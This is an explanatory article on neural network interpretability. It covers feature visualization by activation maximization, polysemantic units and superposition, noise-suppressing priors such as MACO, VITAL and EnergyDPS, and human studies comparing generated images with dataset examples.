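# Feature visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction in neural network interpretability

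## What a hidden layer holds and three ways to read it

Feature visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction are three kinds of methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out these numbers and every intermediate result it computes for a given input, but none of them is labelled. Feature visualization shows what a part of the network responds to. Attribution estimates how much one part contributed to another part or to the output. Dimensionality reduction regroups the numbers into fewer or clearer parts.

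Much of the vocabulary comes from work on a single image classifier, GoogLeNet, which many later papers call Inception-V1. The simplest introduction to the subject is to follow one photograph through that network.

### From pixels to a class

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) describes GoogLeNet, an entry to that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". GoogLeNet set a new state of the art with a twelfth of the parameters of the network that had won two years earlier. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, and its output is a probability for each class. Both are easy to interpret. The hidden layers between them are harder to interpret because their numbers stand for neither colours nor classes.

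A layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a short calculation. It takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b (the bias), and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation for that input. The step that sets negative values to zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without some such step, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new. Activity in an earlier neuron pushes a later neuron's activation up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative.

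GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer (1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 positions in most of the network), and the same weights apply at every position. One set of weights therefore acts as a detector that runs everywhere in the image. A floppy ear in the top left corner and one in the middle excite different neurons with identical weights.

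The last layer produces 1,000 numbers, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) suggests thinking of a logit as the evidence for a class and of the probability as the likelihood of that class given all the evidence. The distinction matters when explaining an output, because the probability of "Labrador retriever" can go up either because the evidence for a Labrador grew or because the evidence for a beagle shrank.

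The last basic notion is the gradient, which measures how fast one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. If the gradient of the Labrador logit with respect to a neuron's activation is 0.2, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.02. During training, the gradient of the error with respect to the weights determines how to adjust them. In interpretability work the weights stay fixed, and researchers take gradients with respect to the pixels or the activations. Many methods of feature visualization and attribution use these gradients. Researchers visualize a unit by following the gradient for many steps to make a new image, and they attribute an output by computing the gradient for an existing image.

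### The block of activations

A photograph of a puppy next to a kitten recurs in this literature, with "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" as the two classes of interest. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes what each hidden layer computes from such a picture as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two axes, x and y, give the position in the image. The third axis holds the channels, one for each detector.

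The layer that Szegedy and colleagues label 4d, and later articles call "mixed4d", has an output of 14 by 14 by 528, or 103,488 activations for one photograph. The photograph has 150,528 numbers. One step on the 14 by 14 grid corresponds to 16 pixels of the input, though each neuron depends on a larger area. The output measures 28 by 28 by 256 near the start of the Inception modules and 7 by 7 by 1,024 at the end, so deeper layers have less spatial detail but more detectors. What the detectors respond to also changes with depth, from edges and curves to wheels, snouts and ears.

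There are several ways to divide the block. The smallest piece is a single neuron, which is one detector at one position, and mixed4d has 103,488 of them. A channel is a 14 by 14 map of where and how strongly one detector fired. The values at one position form a list of 528 numbers, which is everything the layer computed about that spot. *Feature Visualization* writes a neuron as layer[x,y,z] and a channel as layer[:,:,z]; in the same notation, a position would be layer[x,y,:].

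None of these ways of dividing the layer suits every purpose. Adding up all 528 channels at one position shows where something important is in the picture, but not which detectors were responsible. A total for one channel identifies the detector but loses the location. Single neurons keep both, but there are far too many for anyone to read through. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found even the hundreds of channels potentially overwhelming, so they became interested in other groupings.

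Articles in this field use the word "neuron" loosely. "A neuron that responds to dog heads" usually means a channel, because the same weights run at every position. "Unit" is a safer word for any part whose response researchers study. If a layer has 528 channels, the 528 activations at one position are the coordinates of a point in a 528-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space. Each channel is one axis of that space, and a weighted combination, such as half of one channel plus half of another, is a direction between the axes. A unit may also be a direction, since researchers can look for the images that produce a high value along it, just as they can for a channel.

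*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the structure of transformer language models, the kind behind present-day chatbots. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain neurons much like those above, typically four for every dimension of the stream. At the end, an unembedding converts the stream into logits, one for each token that could come next. A block of activations from a language model therefore has one axis for the position in the text, in place of the image axes, and one for the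 neurons or dimensions. There is no reason to expect a single dimension of the residual stream, such as dimension 538, to mean anything on its own, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same behaviour. This argument does not apply to MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each of them individually.

### Three questions

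Feature visualization is used to find out what a single channel responds to in general, such as one of the active channels in the block for the puppy photograph. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a Google blog post that announced their longer article, illustrate the gain with two descriptions of the same event: "neuron 538 fired a little bit" and "the floppy ear detector fired". The result is usually a picture, because a verbal label can hide differences between channels. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

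Knowing that a floppy-ear detector fired doesn't tell us whether it affected the network's output. Attribution is the attempt to estimate what contributed to a result. For example, it can estimate how much the ear detector raised the Labrador logit, which pixels raised it, or which channels in an earlier layer made the ear detector fire. It gives each candidate cause a number for one particular input, whereas a visualization describes a unit across inputs.

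Both kinds of work take for granted that somebody has already chosen the units. Dimensionality reduction is for choosing them. Many channels rise and fall together, or hardly react to a given picture at all, and a factorization of the block can replace hundreds of channels with a handful of groups, each with a strength at every position. The question is which activations belong together. (Szegedy and colleagues also write of "dimension reduction", but they mean something else, the 1×1 convolutions that make GoogLeNet cheaper to run. Those are part of the network. Dimensionality reduction in the present sense is something an analyst does to the activations afterwards.)

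The threefold division is quite recent. In November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in the online journal Distill that two threads were taking shape in the young field, feature visualization and attribution. They noted that the terminology was not yet standard and that attribution had gone by many names, including "feature visualization". An older paper with that term in its title may therefore be about attribution. They listed finding the most meaningful units for understanding a layer's activations among the field's unsolved problems, and admitted that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions.

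Four months later, in the same journal, a larger group including Olah and Satyanarayan named dimensionality reduction alongside the other two and complained that researchers had studied all three as "isolated threads". They wanted to build interactive displays that combined the methods. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote in the blog post that feature visualization alone had left out how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Attribution supplied that connection, and factorization reduced the result to an amount a person could take in. The group did not present the list as complete, and named methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples as a likely addition. Other authors classify interpretability methods quite differently. This three-way division is best understood as sorting methods by the question they answer, and a single technique can answer more than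 one.

### Units with several meanings

All three families work best if each unit has one meaning, but researchers disagree about how often that is true. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in GoogLeNet, persuaded them that the typical neuron is understandable. They acknowledge that many other researchers doubt this, and some of the evidence against it also comes from GoogLeNet.

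The best-known example is channel 55 of the layer mixed4e. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated a varied set of images that activate it, they obtained cats, foxes and cars. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls such neurons "poly-semantic", and the term polysemantic is now used for any unit that responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues investigated whether the unit was detecting something cats and cars have in common, such as a curve or sheen, and concluded that it was not. The images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The unit also differs from another GoogLeNet unit that responds to dog heads from any angle, which are many appearances of a single thing.

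Polysemantic units are hard to label, and they also make weights and attribution scores hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of these the network uses. Similarly, if channel 55 responds to both cats and cars, an attribution score showing that it contributed 0.3 to the output doesn't show whether the contribution came from a cat or a car.

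Early evidence on whether single neurons are the wrong units was mixed. In a 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in activation space were about as meaningful as individual neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered their own experience broadly consistent with both findings, since random directions often looked interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. Results from language models were less encouraging. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

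The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here means some property of the input, such as the presence of a car, though researchers have struggled to agree on a stricter definition. Olah and colleagues found a possible example in GoogLeNet. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars quite cleanly, from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture did not arise because they were hard to tell apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover which of the two was present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

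A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would learn to use these extra directions. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a tiny network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. In one version, with five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were always active. When the features were rarely active, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

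Overlap between directions can produce false readings. Suppose five directions of length one are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two get negative readings. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero. The inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62, which is reduced to 0.31, so the only feature left in the output is one that was not active. Elhage and colleagues call such effects interference. Interference is tolerable if two features seldom occur together but does serious damage if they often do, which is why sparse features favour superposition.

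These experiments prove that superposition can occur in a trained network. They don't show whether it explains the polysemantic units in real networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over. There is reason to expect superposition in language models in particular. The 2021 paper on transformer circuits points out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

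Superposition and polysemanticity are still different, a distinction made in the title of the essay just cited. Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, while superposition is a hypothesis about a whole layer. If two neurons store two features, with both feature directions turned 45 degrees away from the axes, both neurons respond to more than one feature even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition can also occur in a residual stream, which has no neurons to be polysemantic.

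What to use in place of neurons is still an open question. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a larger set of directions from a layer's activations, split some of GoogLeNet's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and found curve detectors that earlier studies of single neurons had missed. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the ordinary MLP neurons of language models form as sparse a set of units as the ones sparse autoencoders find, so researchers may have dismissed neurons too early.

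## Generating images that activate a unit

Whichever unit a researcher picks, be it a neuron, a channel or a direction, the standard way to find out what it responds to is to build an image that gives it a high activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and called it activation maximization. It changes an image step by step and leaves the weights alone:

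1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record the unit's activation, a.
3. Compute the gradient of a with respect to every pixel value.
4. Change each pixel value slightly, in proportion to its gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising, reaches a chosen level, or the number of steps runs out.

In symbols, with x for the image and ε for the size of the step:

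x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

A single backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every pixel value at once.

### Causes and correlates

A simpler option is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. But these dataset examples contain many things at once. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe a unit that fires for a picture of a bird on a branch. The photograph doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch, and more photographs may not help, because birds often sit on branches. An optimized image starts as noise, with neither a bird nor a branch, and the gradient adds only what raises the activation. If a bird appears without a branch, the branch was probably incidental. *Feature Visualization* gives this as a main reason for optimizing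 images, because it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

The features in a generated image can cause a unit to activate and still be accidents of the training data. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images for a classifier's dumbbell class and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The arms apparently raised the network's dumbbell score. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suggest that the training data may not have included any dumbbells without an arm holding them. Dataset examples would also have shown arms, but they wouldn't have shown that the arms affected the score.

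### What to maximize

The quantity to maximize need not be the activation of a single neuron. *Feature Visualization* lists five options:

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| One neuron | layer[x,y,z] |
| One channel | layer[:,:,z], added up over all positions |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | the squares of all activations in the layer, added up |
| A class, by its logit | pre_softmax[k] |
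| A class, by its probability | softmax[k] |

The neuron objective affects only the patch of the image that the neuron depends on. The channel objective rewards the same pattern at every position, so it tends to fill the image with copies. The objective can also target a direction in a layer's activation space. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes a direction that represents a concept such as "car" and maximizes how closely the layer's activations align with it, after dividing by their overall size. Without the division, an image could score well just by raising activations across the whole layer.

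DeepDream, known for its psychedelic pictures, changes an image to increase the sum of the squared activations in a layer. For a unit with activation a, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so units that are already more active get more weight in each change. Mordvintsev and colleagues often started from a photograph instead of noise. If a cloud looked faintly like a bird, each change made it more birdlike, until a detailed bird appeared. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. The images give a sense of how abstract a layer's features are, but they don't show what any single unit responds to.

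To generate an image of a class, most researchers maximize the class's logit rather than its softmax probability. Suppose three classes each have a logit of 2, and so a probability of one third. Raising the Labrador logit to 4 lifts the Labrador's probability to 0.79. Lowering the other two logits to 0 has the same effect, but an image that does this need not look any more like a Labrador. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing logits gave better-looking images, but leaves open whether this is the reason, as gradient ascent through the softmax may just be harder.

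Maximizing the probability can also be useful. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to maximize the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximizing the probability instead favours features that set the hartebeest apart. This makes it the better objective for studying how the network distinguishes the two, provided some other constraint keeps the image recognisable.

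### A unit with one pattern and a unit with two

Two toy units show what the method can recover. The first computes ReLU(w·x), where w is its list of weights and x is the input. Without a limit on x there is no maximum, since doubling an input that activates the unit doubles the activation (leaving out the bias). So let x have a fixed length ρ. The product w·x equals the length of w times ρ times the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the angle is zero. The best input is therefore w itself, scaled to length ρ:

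x* = ρ · w / ‖w‖

With w = (3, 4) and ρ = 1, the maximizing input is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 5. For a first-layer unit, activation maximization only returns the rescaled weights, which could be displayed directly. It becomes useful in deeper layers, whose weights don't apply to pixels.

The second unit computes max(w₁·x, w₂·x), with w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (0, 2), so it responds to two unrelated patterns. If w₁·x is larger at the starting point, the gradient involves only w₁ and the search ends at (1, 0), with an activation of 3. If w₂·x is larger, the search ends at (0, 1), with an activation of 2. Either way, the researcher gets one image that shows only one of the patterns. Running the search many times and keeping the image with the highest activation is worse, because the result is then always (1, 0).

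Erhan and colleagues started from nine noise images for each unit and kept the best result. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They used small networks and two simple datasets, handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same picture, even for units in the third layer. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one best picture, and they suspected that the method had worked so well before because the first datasets were simple.

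### Why the raw result is noise

On a larger image classifier, the procedure described so far mostly produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimized for the class "bell pepper". The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured speckle. Researchers call such patterns high-frequency because the values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

The objective does not favour realistic images, and the vast majority of possible images show nothing recognisable. Tiny changes to many pixels can also add up to a large change in the activation. This phenomenon is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them.

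The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many networks shrink their layers by moving a filter in steps of more than one pixel. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each feed into two outputs while pixels 2, 4 and 6 each feed into one. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from all the outputs it feeds into, so it tends to be larger at every other pixel. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard pattern, which gradient ascent adds to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation but says that nobody fully understands the noise.

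Some of the high-frequency noise in generated images may be informative. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) cites evidence that networks classify new images partly by high-frequency details that people can't make out. If so, removing the noise also removes something the network uses.

### Suppressing the noise

The most direct remedy is a frequency penalty. Instead of a(x), the researcher maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where R measures how rough the image is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real sharp features, such as edges, so some researchers blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and leaves edges mostly intact.

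Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step. Speckle that depends on the exact pixel grid stops activating the unit when the image moves by a pixel, but a larger feature such as a floppy ear still activates it. *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. It repeats this at each of 2,560 steps. *SALVE* (2025) combines such transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values to visualize the components that a sparse autoencoder finds.

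*Feature Visualization* also runs gradient ascent on a different representation of the image, which it calls a decorrelated space. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. In natural images the broad waves are much stronger. The program therefore stores the image as a list of wave strengths, each divided by a typical value w for its frequency, and runs gradient ascent on that list. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave's strength then changes in proportion to w². If w is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the same gradient changes the fine wave a hundred times less. Changing one number in the list also changes many neighbouring pixels together. A similar rescaling removes the correlation between red, green and blue.

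In principle, this method shouldn't rule out any image, and the images with the highest activation stay the same. It changes the path the search takes and therefore which local maximum it reaches. *Feature Visualization* reports that the method produces much better images, and produces them faster, but leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also regularizes it. The method still seems to reduce noise when all other regularizers are turned off.

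The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a second model that has learned what real images look like. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016) reports synthetic images that look almost real. In this method, by Nguyen and colleagues, a generator network G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. Gradient ascent changes the code to maximize the unit's activation, a(G(h)), so the search covers only images that the generator can produce.

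The drawback of using a generator is that it becomes hard to tell which features of an image come from the generator and which from the classifier. With weak restraints, an image for the "bell pepper" class often shows scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the classifier learned the shape of a pepper or only the look of its skin, though they add that pixel-by-pixel optimization may be the cause. A generator will produce whole peppers because it was trained to make realistic pictures, so a whole pepper in the image isn't evidence that the classifier needs one.

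In all these methods, a stronger prior makes the image more natural but less informative about the unit. With no prior, everything in the image comes from the unit, but a person can't interpret it. Dataset examples, at the other extreme, are perfectly natural, but a photo of a bird on a branch doesn't show which of the two activates the unit.

### Several pictures for one unit

None of these remedies helps with the toy unit that had two patterns. For this case, *Feature Visualization* optimizes several images at once and adds a diversity term, which is higher when the images differ. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a total activation of 5, while two copies of (1, 0) have a total of 6, so the pair scores higher if the penalty for identical images is greater than 1.

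For real images, a comparison pixel by pixel would count a shifted copy as a different picture. The article instead compares which channels fire together. For each image it computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, with an entry for every two channels i and j in a layer:

G(i,j) = Σ layer[x,y,i] · layer[x,y,j], added up over all positions x, y

The sum discards location, so two images with the same textures in different places have similar tables. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between these tables over all pairs of images.

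Unit 143 of the layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. A single optimized image contains two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dog heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all have the texture of fur. The dataset examples are broadly consistent with this, and include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur. In a deeper layer, the diversity term shows that unit 9 of mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball. It also produced the cats, foxes and cars of the polysemantic channel in mixed4e.

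The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and doesn't necessarily separate the facets in a natural way. A person might want footballs in one picture and golf balls in another, but the optimization may mix them. Nguyen and colleagues describe an older approach that sorts the training images into clusters and starts each search from the average of one cluster. The facets then follow real divisions in the data, though the method can find only facets that the data contain.

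### What the images show

*Feature Visualization* came with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet. As depth increases, the pictures show edges, then textures, patterns, parts of objects, and finally something close to whole objects, according to the Google blog post that announced the paper. Maximizing a "black and white" channel together with a "mosaic" channel produced a black and white mosaic, which is some evidence that directions between the channels are meaningful too.

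Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar order in MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Images for the first three layers they looked at showed edges and fine textures, those for the middle layers showed honeycombs and grids, and those for layers towards the end showed fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Their images from a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image, were more diffuse and harder to name. These descriptions rest on people's judgements of what the images show. The progression from simple to complex is clear enough to be convincing on that basis, but the label on any one channel is much less certain.

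### Deeper networks and newer methods

The recipe that worked for GoogLeNet, a small network by later standards, breaks down on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do. They had not seen this in older networks, and suspect that favouring low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep networks.

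MACO, the method from Fel's group, fixes the magnitude, or strength, of each wave that makes up the image and lets the gradient change only the phase, which determines where the wave's crests fall. It sets each magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs. Fel's group chose this split because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes prevents excess high-frequency energy from building up, so MACO needs no penalty term and only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. It also keeps a running record of the pixel gradients and makes regions transparent where the gradients stayed small.

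The evaluation scored 500 class images from each of three networks in three ways. A plausibility score measures how far an image's activations inside the network lie from those of real photographs of its class. FID, a standard measure for image generators, compares the set of generated images with a set of real ones. Transferability is the share of images that six other classifiers assign to the intended class. MACO beat the 2017 Fourier method on all three measures. For example, MobileNet correctly classified 93% of the MACO images generated from a ResNet, compared with 36% of the Fourier images. For images generated from a vision transformer, the figures were 48% and 37%.

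Images that look normal do better on these scores. An image that exposed a peculiarity of one network would transfer badly to the other six, even if it was accurate. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature might require an unnatural spectrum, which would lower the scores. They also found that removing the cropping, noise and transparency raised the logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but worsened the plausibility and FID scores. In a separate test with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict which picture would activate a unit more, while images from the older methods made no significant difference.

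*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the generated image until each channel in a few layers has the same distribution of activations as it does for a set of reference images, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. The reference images are random photographs of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the photograph patches that activate it most. A picture covered in dog eyes doesn't match them, since real photographs don't activate an eye channel in dozens of places.

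The comparison matches values within each channel by rank, regardless of their positions in the reference image. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and 2, 9 and 4 in the reference. The highest reference value becomes the target for the highest generated value, the second highest for the second highest, and so on, so the targets are 9, 2 and 4. The loss is the average squared difference, here (16 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6, and its gradient shows how to change the pixels.

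Matching generated images to real photographs can reintroduce features that only co-occur with what the unit detects. If a unit detects beaks, its reference images probably contain grass, so the generated image will too. To counter this, VITAL weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target unit, computed with an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Whether this removes the grass depends on how accurate the estimate is.

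On a ResNet50, the network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the right class, against 29.4% for MACO. Görgün and colleagues also tested whether the images were recognisable to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP classified 66.6% of VITAL's images correctly, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. This second test matters because images the network classifies correctly may not be recognisable to another model. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses stored statistics of real images, scored 100% with the network but only 29.9% with CLIP. The 58 people in a user study also preferred VITAL's images. However, VITAL uses real photographs of the class, while MACO uses only an average spectrum of real photographs, so some of VITAL's advantage may come from the photographs and reveal little about the network.

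Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image because it can be quite unlike a typical one, even under a good prior. If every pixel varies independently around mid-grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but random samples look like noise. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found an extreme case in a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-selective brain region, the model predicted a response to their optimized images about four times as high as its response to a photograph of a face.

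Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution of images instead. Of all the distributions in which the unit's average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution has a simple form:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how strongly the activation affects the sampling. If β is 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. If β is 0.5 and one image's activation is 2 higher than another's, the ratio of the first image's probability to the second's is about 2.7 times what it is under p(x).

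EnergyDPS samples from an approximation of this distribution with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that estimate, and uses the gradient to adjust the image. Erhan's group used the same kind of gradient, but EnergyDPS produces a set of varied samples.

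The group tested EnergyDPS on 100 components of DINOv3, a large vision model, obtained with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, which made the comparison of images fairer. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42. On another, EnergyDPS scored 6.78 and MACO 4.49, but DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts, came within 0.04 of EnergyDPS. In a blind comparison, four people and two AI models also found a clearer shared meaning in the EnergyDPS sets.

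The automatic measures depend only on the picture, not on the unit. A diffusion model can add plausible surroundings that the unit doesn't respond to, just as a generator can fill in the rest of a pepper. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model. Their method is also slower than direct optimization and needs more memory, because each sample takes many denoising steps.

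## Whether generated images show what a unit does

A generated image can look natural but give people little understanding of the unit it represents. Researchers test how well such images work by showing them to people and asking them to predict how the unit responds to other images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside a network rather than on its final output.

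### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

The test used channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated a channel, and the other side showed nine that activated it very little. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and the participant had to pick the photograph with the high activation. The references were either images generated by the method from *Feature Visualization* or dataset examples. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

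| Experiment and references shown | Correct with generated images | Correct with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (10 people), nine high and nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment (23 people), nine high and nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one high only | 64% | 73% |

The generated images helped, since people with no reference images were close to chance. But dataset examples, which Borowski's group had included only as a baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples and were more often highly confident when they were right. The advantage held for both experts and laypeople and in most layers. It also held for channels that *Feature Visualization* had identified as easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain it.

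Participants disagreed about how intuitive the generated images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had picked the right photograph, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

One objection is that the test favours dataset examples, because participants judge which of two photographs looks more like the references, and a photograph resembles other photographs more than it resembles a synthetic image. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. That is a fair answer if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs. However, the test can't check the main argument for optimized images, that they separate causes from correlates. In the example of the bird on a branch, a participant who wrongly concludes that the channel responds to branches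 will still pick the right photograph, because it also contains a branch. The mistake would show up only on less familiar inputs, such as a bare branch, and the test had none because all its query photographs came from the extremes of natural activation.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain-coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels. The square was where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, if a photograph shows a bird on a branch, someone who knows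 that the channel responds to the bird should expect covering the branch to make little difference.

The experiments involved 323 people recruited online and two experts. The main comparison had five groups of 50, each with different references:

- generated images
- dataset examples
- a mixture of the two
- dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references

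People without references were right 60% of the time. Those with generated images scored 67%, and the other three groups between 66% and 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. The two experts, who had designed the task, did just 1 to 6 percentage points better than the recruits.

Simple rules came close to these scores. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer region. References of any kind therefore raised scores only a few points above what people could achieve by guessing from the photograph alone.

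Neither dataset examples nor generated images had an advantage in this task. The result is weaker evidence against generated images than it may seem, because all the references together made a difference of only about seven points, so one kind was unlikely to beat another by much. A square of fixed size also can't cover exactly the feature that matters. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that some trials were hard whichever references participants saw. Still, if generated images made it clear what causes a unit to activate, they should have had an advantage here.

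### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

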